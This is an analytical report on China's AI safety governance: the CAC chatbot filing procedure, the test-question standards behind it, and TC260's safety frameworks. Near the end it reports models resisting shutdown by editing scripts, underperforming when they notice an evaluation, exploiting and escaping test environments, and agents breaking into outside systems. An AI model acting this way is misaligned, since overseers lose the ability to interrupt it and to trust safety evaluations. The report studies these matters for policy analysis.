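# China's AI safety institutions as evidence about safety culture under authoritarian rule

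## Safety culture, the Chinese party-state and the bodies that govern AI

China governs artificial intelligence through national safety standards, bodies that test models, a filing procedure that public chatbots must pass, and safety pledges from developers. Since February 2025 it has also had the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes CnAISDA as a coalition of existing institutions rather than a new agency. These arrangements are part of a party-state, in which Communist Party bodies direct the government. Some Western analysts argue that authoritarian states will build advanced AI less carefully than democracies, and China's AI safety institutions are the most direct evidence available on this question.

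The answer matters because a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human direction and nobody has a clear way to regain control, could begin in any country whose developers build capable enough models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says current models cannot cause one. Preventing one therefore depends heavily on whether the organisations that build later models notice the warning signs and stop.

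Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, made the pessimistic case in the Foreign Affairs article *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023). They began with the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster, which they blamed on a flawed reactor design and operators' mistakes, made worse by "authoritarian crisis bungling". In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley gave four reasons to expect something similar from China: a loose safety culture in which a technology's promise nearly always outweighs its risk, a drive to try what more cautious Americans will not, a long record of mismanaged crises, and a state that makes the public forget disasters.

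Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state, made a narrower point on a Stanford Engineering podcast. She expects some mistakes with new technologies and would rather they happened in a democracy, where Congress holds hearings and reporters investigate, than in China, where she expects officials to hide them, as she believes they did with COVID. Her claim is about what follows an accident, while Drexel and Kelley also expect more accidents. Either claim could be true without the other, since a country might have few accidents and conceal all of them.

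*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that authoritarian states keep order partly by threatening people, and that threats do not work on an autonomous AI agent. But democracies cannot threaten software either, so the argument does little to distinguish the two kinds of government. Drexel and Kelley took their Chinese examples mostly from outside AI (He Jiankui's gene editing, the COVID and SARS outbreaks), and they were speaking in 2023, before most of China's AI safety standards and pledges existed.

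### What safety culture means

The term "safety culture" comes from Chernobyl too. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in a 1986 report on the accident. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and the people who work there, that give nuclear safety overriding priority and the attention its significance warrants. The group expected everyone in the industry to reply, "But this is what we do already". Since nobody can observe an attitude directly, it told readers to look for tangible signs and supplied long lists of questions to ask governments, regulators and plants.

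James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, called this definition "something of a 'motherhood' statement", an ideal with no means of reaching it. Reason, who wrote about accidents in organisations, preferred to describe four parts of a safety culture that managers can build. In a reporting culture, people report their own errors and near misses. They do so only in a just culture, which rewards candour but still punishes recklessness. A flexible culture lets experts on the spot take over from the hierarchy in an emergency. A learning culture draws the right conclusions from this information and makes the necessary reforms. Reason called the result an "informed culture", which he equated with a safety culture.

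Aviation supplied the working examples. Pilots in the United States who promptly report an inadvertent violation to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System are not fined or suspended, unless the case involves a crime or an accident or the pilot is a repeat offender. NASA collects the reports, and a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, punishes violations. Reports rose from about 400 a month at the start to more than 2,000 by the mid-1990s. At British Airways, which made a similar promise, reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, and the number in the severe and high-risk categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. These figures are good evidence that people report more problems when they are protected from punishment, but weaker evidence that this protection prevents crashes.

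Reason wrote about organisations, so applying his ideas to a political system requires a further step. He held that national cultures form around shared values, while organisational cultures form around shared practices. The IAEA's group provided part of the link to government by saying that legislation sets the national basis for safety culture, and that governments create a climate for it when they give regulators enough staff, money and power and keep others from interfering. A regime can therefore weaken safety culture through its practices, for instance by punishing people who report accidents, whatever its engineers value.

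Five markers follow from these two sources. An outsider can look for each of them in Chinese AI.

1. Authority to stop a project. The IAEA's group wanted safety to override production and schedules when they clash. In AI, the test is whether anyone in a company or in government can halt a model's training or release on safety grounds, and whether anyone has done so.
2. Independence of those who check. The group asked governments to minimise conflicts of interest and to shield regulators from pressure. It also wanted large organisations to run separate internal safety units that report to senior management. What matters for an AI tester is who funds it, who appoints its staff and who can overrule it.
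3. Open reporting of bad news. Sanctions must not push people to conceal errors. One of the IAEA's questions is whether the regulator routinely publishes reports on important safety problems.
4. Resources set against production pressure. Safety staff need enough people and money to work without undue haste, and pay should not reward output alone. The IAEA also asks whether regulators' budgets have kept pace with the growth of the industry.
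5. Learning from incidents. Someone should analyse every significant event together with the staff involved, then make the corrections on time. The group treated the thoroughness of these reviews, and the strength of the response, as important indicators in themselves.

When applied to AI, the markers show whether an institution has the right form more easily than whether it works. That matters because, as the IAEA's group warned, good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. An inspector can check a nuclear plant's habits against its record of shutdowns and radiation doses, but no such record exists for loss of control of AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* calls assessing that risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

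### *Anquan*, frontier risk and content control

Anyone applying the markers to Chinese documents first faces a translation problem, because the word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* explains that English speakers tend to keep the two apart, with safety concerning general harms, such as those from a faulty aircraft, and security usually implying an adversary. *Anquan* also covers political security, meaning the protection of the Party's rule.

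Translators of Chinese AI documents have to choose between "safety" and "security". A 2025 Chinese national standard for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, has "security" in its own English title. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, chose "safety" for its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), because it judged that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. Yet the first risk in the standard's appendix is incitement to subvert state power, which few English readers would describe as a matter of either safety or security. Conversely, a Chinese paper translated in DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019) introduces its subject with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the worries of Stephen Hawking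 and Elon Musk, which sounds much more like safety.

Foreign readers have to judge from context what Chinese documents mean by "AI safety". Alex Colville of the China Media Project warned in 2025 against assuming that the signatories of a Chinese AI safety pledge mean what Western researchers mean, because the standards behind the phrase rank political risks first. It would also be wrong to dismiss all *anquan* work as censorship. The meaning of "controllable", another stock word in Chinese AI policy, also depends on context. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do the work of AI safety institutes, cites the analyst Matt Sheehan's finding that in Party usage the word has mostly meant the state's control over AI. But the survey also describes a 2023 paper by a government think tank in which "control" plainly includes human control over the machines, since the paper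 repeats researchers' warnings that powerful models could surpass human intelligence and dominate the Earth.

Two narrower terms avoid the ambiguity. Frontier risk means the risk of severe harm from the most capable models, such as loss of control or a model helping someone develop a biological weapon. Content control means state rules on what may be said or shown, especially on political subjects. One example is the entry in the 2025 standard's appendix against content that harms "the national image". Much of *anquan* falls under neither term, including gender discrimination, trade secrets and privacy, which the same appendix covers.

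### The bodies and who answers to whom

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads on AI regulation. It writes most of the binding rules, enforces them and runs the filing procedure. It is also the country's main online censor. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) describes it as one institution with two names, a state regulator and the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, chairs that commission, and the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, according to Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China*. The China Media Project places the CAC directly under the propaganda department, but the 2018 restructuring notice that DigiChina cites places it under the Party's Central Committee.

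The CAC has great authority to stop companies but reports little publicly. In July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing firm DiDi raised $4.4 billion on the New York stock exchange, the CAC opened a security review, suspended new registrations and soon ordered Chinese app stores to remove DiDi's apps. A year later it fined the firm $1.2 billion and withheld the full decision on national security grounds. DigiChina found that the CAC, unlike most agencies, publishes neither its budget nor its internal structure. In DiDi's case, the CAC used its authority to protect data and national security rather than to prevent accidents, though DigiChina suspected political motives. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* expects that the CAC would make the decision if China ever blocked an AI model as unsafe.

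The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) answers to the State Council, China's cabinet, and is responsible for the growth of the AI industry and for many technical standards. The ministry includes the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that also tests models. CAICT manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), whose members include companies and universities. This structure is relevant to the second marker because the testers belong to a ministry that is also responsible for promoting the technology they test.

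TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes many of the AI safety standards. It belongs to the national standards body and works under the CAC's guidance. Regulated companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped to draft the 2025 standard, as did CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that a CNCERT official publicly commended the second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework.

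ESMT Berlin's *Inside China's cyber system* found that the CAC, the MIIT, the public security ministry and TC260 have overlapping responsibilities for cybersecurity standards and rules, and that they sometimes conflict. The IAEA's group wanted clear lines of authority for safety matters, and the Chinese arrangement does poorly by that standard on paper.

### The ladder of norms

Party leaders set the direction from above the legal system. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee, called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. In a later statement, the leadership asked for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which *AI Safety in China #20* counted among the most specific language on safety mechanisms in any high-level document up to then. Officials take their priorities from such statements, but what developers must do depends on the legal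 system.

| Rung | Example in AI | Binding force |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Cybersecurity Law | Binding; China had no dedicated AI law at the end of 2025 |
| Regulation | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services | Binding on those who offer the services |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | GB 45438-2025, on marking AI-generated content | Binding |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | GB/T 45654-2025, on basic safety requirements for generative AI | No legal duty in principle, but it supports the filing procedure |
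| Practice guide or technical document | TC260's February 2024 document on generative AI safety | Guidance, though developers' self-assessments largely followed it in 2024 |
| Framework | AI Safety Governance Framework | Voluntary |

The table simplifies the upper levels. Most of what English speakers call Chinese AI regulations are departmental rules, which are binding, unlike an agency's opinions and notices. DigiChina noted that some laws distinguish CAC provisions from ordinary departmental rules, so the exact legal status of the CAC's rules is somewhat uncertain. Given the CAC's powers, companies have little reason to challenge it over this.

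Documents low in the legal hierarchy can matter more than their rank suggests. Recommended standards create no obligation in principle, as the law firm CMS explains in *AI laws and regulation in China*, but they show where regulators are heading, and companies commonly use them as a guide to compliance. According to Kwan Yee Ng's *AI Policy in China*, binding rules required generative AI developers to assess the safety of their own services before registering them, and the assessments largely followed TC260's technical document, which was not itself binding. That document then became the basis for GB/T 45654-2025. A developer that ignores the standard breaks no law, but it still has to get its chatbot through the CAC's filing. CSET doubted how far anyone could enforce the stricter parts, given the "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" among Chinese AI companies.

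## The political content tests a public chatbot must pass

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first satisfy the CAC about the chatbot's answers on political subjects. This requirement comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other central government agencies issued in July 2023. The first content rule in the Measures is to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", which rules out inciting subversion, harming the nation's image and undermining national unity. The Measures also cover discrimination, copyright, privacy and accuracy.

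### Whom the Interim Measures cover

The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, either directly or through an interface (API) that lets other software call the model. Companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies are exempt if they develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public.

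The draft of April 2023 had no such exemption. The agencies added it after public comments, according to *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023). The commentary credits the exemption with greatly reducing the burden on developers during research and reassuring companies that wanted to use generative AI in their own offices. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* reports that overseas operations and non-public research, such as military work, are also outside the filing system.

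This boundary makes sense for content control, because a model that the public cannot use cannot spread forbidden content to them. It suits frontier risk badly, because a model could escape its developer's control, or help an employee write malware, before any public launch, when the Measures give the CAC no role. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* summarises an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helped to draft the technical standards behind the filing procedure. According to the summary, Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, and depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

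The Measures also do not mention open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. It is therefore unclear what the Measures require of a developer that publishes such a model but runs no service in China.

Of the services the Measures cover, only those with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a safety assessment and file. Regulators read this phrase broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots and image generators. Still, whether a service must file depends on whether it could influence the public, regardless of how capable its underlying model is.

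### How filing works

The Measures direct generative AI companies to register in a system that the CAC had already built for recommendation algorithms. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 and found that in practice the CAC was running a second, much stricter procedure for generative AI. The older registration had become largely a formality. One of the lawyers explained that "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later".

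A local government guide, the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the stricter procedure for companies in that city:

1. Self-assessment. The company gets a form from the provincial cyberspace office, tests its own model and writes a safety assessment report.
2. Submission. It sends the provincial office the report, its service agreement and privacy policy, its rules for data labellers, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also supplies test accounts, some with its additional content filter switched on and some without, so officials can see what the model produces unaided.
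3. Provincial testing. The office checks the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
4. National review. The CAC examines the documents again and carries out its own technical review. It then issues a filing number, or the company has to file afresh.

A company that only calls someone else's filed model through an API registers with the local cyberspace office without submitting a safety assessment report.

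The CAC has not published its test questions. All the industry insiders Bit Wise consulted agreed that content would be the main concern. Euronews (2024), relaying a Financial Times report, described CAC officials testing models with questions on political topics and Xi Jinping. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced the testing to other agencies, but nobody has identified those agencies. The process typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk, and The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* cites an employee of a Hangzhou company who described months of trial and error.

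Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators had turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The Guangzhou guide and Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, since officials test the model before launch and can keep it offline.

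Filing does well on the first marker of a safety culture, the authority to stop a project, but worse on open reporting. The CAC announces the services that complete filing but not those that fall short, and companies can usually adjust a model that falls short and try again. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many launches the CAC has delayed, or why.

Oversight continues after approval. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. Inspectors can require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms. The technical standards call for a new self-assessment after "important" updates but do not define "important". Regulators can suspend services that break the rules. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI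 products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and another 955 applications had completed the simpler registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC and its provincial offices handled 497 successful filings in those ten months, more than the 446 in all of 2025.

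This growth strains the people doing the checks. In mid-2024, when fewer than 200 services had filed, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was already struggling to keep up and was considering fully reviewing only high-risk models. In August 2024, the CAC's director promised to "optimize the filing process" and cut companies' compliance costs.

### The 31 risks

Companies at first based their self-assessments on TC260-003, a document from TC260 dated February 2024. Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, and the full text is in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The two documents list the same 31 risks in five categories, and their numerical requirements are nearly all the same.

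| Category | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum keywords per risk | Minimum test questions per risk | Minimum "should refuse" questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 100 | 50 | 20 |
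| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | None | 20 | None |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to physical or mental health | None | 20 | None |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine, finance or critical infrastructure | None | 20 | None |

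Developers must deal with these risks starting when they choose training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, a developer must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning it contains any of the 29 risks in the first four categories, the developer may not collect from that source. After collection, the developer must check again and discard any source that exceeds the same limit.

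The developer then has to filter all the remaining data and test the result. People examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of what it checks must pass.

TC260-003 also forbade training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. GB/T 45654-2025 omits that clause, though developers that use foreign data must still combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. Enforcement of the data rules is probably patchy. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* reports that several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise the requirements to trace data and respect intellectual property are hard to enforce. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing also argued that companies can conceal non-compliant data.

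The keyword library must have at least 10,000 entries, and developers must update it at least once a week. They use it, together with software that classifies text by risk, to screen training data, users' questions and the model's answers. The only categories it has to cover are politics and discrimination, whose minimums add up to 2,500 keywords, so developers choose the other 7,500.

### The question banks and pass marks

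Developers also write three banks of test questions and draw random samples from them.

The largest bank has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The developer asks the model at least 1,000 of them and has people judge the answers, then repeats the test with automated checks. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

A second bank contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, all in the political and discrimination categories. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more.

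The third bank prevents developers from passing by making a model refuse everything sensitive. It contains at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300 or more. Developers therefore need to build a chatbot that discusses the Chinese political system in an approved way, which is harder than building one that stays silent.

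Suppose a developer builds the smallest permitted main bank, with 2,000 questions, and includes the minimum of 50 on inciting subversion. If it draws 1,000 questions at random, about 25 will concern subversion. The model can give up to 100 bad answers and still pass, whatever risks they concern, because no individual risk has its own pass mark. A model that answered all 25 subversion questions badly and everything else well would score 97.5% and pass.

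The same model could also pass the refusal test. The smallest permitted bank has 500 questions, 20 of them on subversion, so a random sample of 300 will contain about 12 of those. The model has to refuse at least 285 of the 300, so it could answer all 12 questions on subversion, refuse the other 288, and pass with a score of 96%. In the third test, it could refuse up to 15 of 300 harmless questions and still pass.

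Such a model would probably not get through filing, because officials run their own tests and often expect more than the published minimum. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, recommends a main bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97%, according to Bit Wise. At 97%, the model could answer at most nine of the 300 questions it should refuse, so its 12 answers on subversion would fail it. The published pass marks are best read as a minimum for the developer's own paperwork.

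Developers have much control over that paperwork. They write the questions, run the tests and judge the answers. They may hire an outside assessor, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost none had. TC260-003 instead relied on personal responsibility. According to CSET's translation, an in-house report had to be signed by the company's legal representative and the heads of the safety and legal assessments, though the legal representative could sign in two of these roles. A company that missed some requirements could still submit a report concluding that it "partially" met them, if it explained why. Independent checking, the second marker, thus depends almost entirely on the officials' tests, which outsiders cannot examine.

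Commentators differ on how demanding the question banks are. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* treats them as the Chinese form of red-teaming. Bit Wise, who analysed the May 2024 draft, objected that a developer could pass with simple questions, without trying to trick the model by, for instance, presenting a forbidden question as academic research. The final standard goes slightly further than Bit Wise's description, suggesting that developers use questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs" during training, but only as one example of a suitable measure. The tests with pass marks still do not require developers to try to trick the model.

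### Weapons, malware, deception and self-replication

TC260-003 was mostly about content, but it contained one sentence on frontier risk. Developers were to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI, be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and focus on the possible use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

The sentence came with no test, because it was in the fourth chapter, on general provisions, and the safety assessment covered only chapters five to eight. The list of 31 risks doesn't mention weapons, malware, deception or self-replication either, so a developer could complete the whole assessment without asking the model about any of them.

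The May 2024 draft of the national standard dropped the sentence, as Bit Wise noticed, and the final version did not restore it. GB/T 45654-2025 does require developers to inspect their models for backdoors, hidden weaknesses that an attacker can trigger, and to monitor for malicious inputs. These measures protect the model from attackers rather than prevent it from helping them. A developer could include a question about making explosives under "promotion of terrorism" or harm to another person's health, but the standard does not require one.

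TC260 has addressed frontier risks in separate, non-binding frameworks. The only explicit mention of them in the filing procedure was a sentence that required no testing and has since been removed. The CAC may ask about weapons in its unpublished tests, but without evidence that it does, a filing number is no reason to believe that anyone has checked whether a model can help build a weapon.

### What approved chatbots say

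To see what the political categories mean in practice, Alex Colville of the China Media Project examined sample test questions that one of the main bodies behind the standard had helped to write. Their sellers marketed them as a supplement to the standard. In these questions, the listed risks had very broad meanings. Advocacy of human rights counted as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". Academic research or public art could count as terrorism or extremism, and negative foreign opinion of China as a risk to national security.

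Colville then tried three models: GLM-4.5 from Zhipu AI, Qwen3 from Alibaba and a version of DeepSeek's R1. He asked them in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, a subject listed under "undermining national unity" in the sample questions. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named no programmes and replied that the Chinese government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Qwen3 recommended some, but added government-sponsored initiatives and praised Uyghur culture "within the boundary of maintaining national unity and social harmony". When asked about the democratisation process in Taiwan, Zhipu's model denied that there was one.

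Colville's trial was small, with a few questions to three models, and he chose subjects on which he expected trouble, but other tests point the same way. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, including Baidu's and Alibaba's, kept strictly to official narratives when asked questions in Chinese from accounts set to New York. A further China Media Project investigation, described in CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, found that Qwen3 generated rules for itself such as "Focus on China's achievements and contributions to the world" when asked about China. For questions about the United States, Kenya or Belgium, its rule was to be "neutral and objective".

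The controls also seem to extend to the models themselves. Colville put at least one of his questions to DeepSeek's model through OpenRouter, an outside provider, which bypassed any filter on DeepSeek's website. The restriction remained, which suggests that it was trained into the model.

China Media Project argues from this evidence that important parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Colville cites the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who counts authoritarian regimes' use of AI to manipulate information and shape public opinion among the catastrophic risks of AI. If Hilton is right, a chatbot that does well on the political questions adds to a danger that AI safety is supposed to reduce.

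The argument is persuasive about the aims of the political tests, but it is weaker as evidence that Chinese developers are careless. Companies that spend months adjusting a model until a regulator accepts it show some of the discipline a safety culture needs, though they apply it to a goal most foreign safety researchers would reject.

### How many of the risks are ordinary

The main reply to Colville is that most of the listed risks would be familiar in any country. Twenty-three of the 31 fall outside the category of core socialist values, and even that category includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which online platforms in many democracies also restrict. CSET's translators noted that algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement are widely recognised internationally as concerns. GB/T 45654-2025 also contains consumer protections that have little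 to do with politics. Users must be able to stop a company from training on their conversations, in no more than four clicks if the control is in a menu, and guardians must be able to limit how long children use a service.

There is also a fair case for some local testing. Chinese developers of AI benchmarks complain that English-language tests favour the knowledge and values of the countries that produce them. China Media Project's *How AI is tested for loyalty* (2025) accepts that the problem is real and cites a 2024 study which found that ChatGPT's models had the cultural biases of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

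The number of ordinary risks on the list overstates how much they matter, though. Discrimination does receive serious attention, with as many test questions per risk as the political category and half as many keywords. Privacy, trade secrets, defamation and inaccurate medical advice receive much less. Developers do not need keywords or refusal questions for any of them, and the 14 risks in their three categories need only 280 of the 2,000 questions in the main bank. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 140 of those questions. A chatbot could give bad answers to 100 of them and still pass if it made no mistakes on politics or discrimination.

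## Loss of control in China's national AI safety frameworks and standards

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers the frontier risks that its filing standard omits. The framework lists AI risks and recommends precautions against them. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024. Each new version has described loss of control more concretely, but all three are voluntary.

The CAC guided the drafting of each version of the framework. TC260 led the work on version 1.0, which is dated 9 September 2024 in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a translation by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. CNCERT organised version 2.0. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) lists Alibaba, Huawei, universities and leading research labs among those named in version 2.0's acknowledgements. Version 3.0 came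 out on 14 September 2026. The official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two of the drafters, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, and lists research institutes and companies as participants.

The framework is not law. Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment compare version 2.0 to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also guidance. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory but regulators may use it as a benchmark when supervising companies.

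### From a future scenario to reported behaviour

Version 1.0 states that one cannot rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes this as the first explicit scenario of its kind in a Chinese AI safety framework. In version 2.0, the same sequence begins with a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. Version 2.0 also added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked to threats to human survival.

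Version 2.0 also warned that terrorists could use AI systems to retrieve knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and it recommended keeping sensitive data from these fields out of training sets. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the document's most important changes because it brought existential risks into policy.

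Both earlier versions presented loss of control as something that might happen one day. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats part of the problem as current. Its preface says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models optimise themselves and improve recursively. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system helps to build a better system, which then helps to build an even better one, so progress could speed up while people contribute less and less. The framework says that people should watch whether the speed and direction of the technology go beyond what humans can foresee and control, but it does not predict a bad outcome.

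In the column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) cites the framework's warning and urges the United States and China to slow their race and let their companies and researchers share safety information directly. The preface itself does not call for a slowdown.

Version 3.0 also lists unexpected behaviour among the inherent risks of AI models, next to hallucination and vulnerability to attack. In pursuit of a goal, a model may break rules, take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions. A box beside this entry describes three kinds of behaviour that the drafters attribute to industry reports:

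- After users told them to shut down, some models kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some models noticed that they were in an evaluation, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a more favourable result.
- Some models exploited weaknesses in a test environment to raise their scores, escaped from it and broke into real systems outside.

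The drafters conclude that such behaviour threatens people's ability to control and interrupt AI, as well as the validity of safety evaluations. China's own filing procedure depends on asking a model questions and judging its answers, so a model that behaves differently under test could pass without being safe.

The box names no models or developers, but Reuters had covered two cases that summer. In July, OpenAI agents escaped and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. If the drafters had such cases in mind, they took only weeks to put them into a national document. That would count in China's favour on learning from incidents, the fifth marker of a safety culture, although the drafters rely on what companies and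 researchers reported and describe no investigation of their own.

A second box concerns cyberattacks that AI carries out by itself. An agent (an AI system that performs tasks rather than only answering questions) may have permission to use networks, run programs and change files. If its constraints, isolation and monitoring are weak, a mistake in its reasoning can lead directly to a harmful action. An agent with no malicious purpose may start an attack to complete a legitimate task. In severe cases, according to the box, the result could be a large-scale cyber incident without any warning.

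National security probably helps explain why the framework gives cyberattacks so much space. On 13 September 2026, the day before version 3.0 appeared, State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned that advanced American AI could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, citing Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, The Straits Times reported. The framework's section on cybersecurity also warns that uneven AI development upsets the balance of cyber capabilities. Chinese officials therefore have a reason to take this frontier risk seriously even if they doubt that AI could escape human control altogether.

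Agents are the main new subject of version 3.0. The framework sorts their risks into four groups: misuse of identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. A nine-page appendix, almost a fifth of the Chinese text, sets out a risk management framework for agents. The principle on preventing loss of control also singles out uncontrolled agent behaviour as a prominent risk.

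This widens the meaning of "loss of control". Most of the problems in the four groups are familiar from ordinary computer security, such as stolen credentials, excessive permissions and poisoned data. An agent that deletes the wrong files because someone tampered with its memory is out of control in a much milder sense than a system that nobody can shut down. Tight permissions and constant monitoring guard against the milder problem and may also help with the severe one. But a reader who counts mentions of loss of control in Chinese documents will overestimate how much attention the severe problem gets.

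### Five levels of risk

Version 1.0 introduced only the idea of grading AI systems. Version 2.0 set out five levels of risk, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on the setting in which the AI is used, how intelligent it is, and the scale of its use. A highly capable system that helps run a national power grid would presumably rank far above a simple chatbot for a small shop.

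The scheme gives developers little guidance so far. Sheehan and Singer called it "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and its drafters asked sector regulators to adapt it. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on classification and grading. Version 3.0 keeps the same three factors and calls for precautions that match the grade.

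Two of the factors depend on how people use a system. These factors work well for grading a medical chatbot or a self-driving car, but less well for a powerful new model that its developer is still testing in private. Such a model has few users and perhaps no application, so only its level of intelligence would raise its grade. The planned standard may have the same problem, since its working title refers to grading AI "applications". The filing procedure has a similar gap because it begins only when a company prepares to serve the public.

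### What developers should do

In version 1.0, TC260 gave separate advice to developers, service providers and users. Version 2.0 rearranged the advice by stage, from research and development through deployment and operation to use. Geopolitechs, which counted more than 30 measures in version 2.0, described it as an "instruction manual" and version 1.0 as a "declaration". In version 2.0, TC260 advises developers to make sure they can return to an earlier version of a model, check outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment, and keep logs once a system is running.

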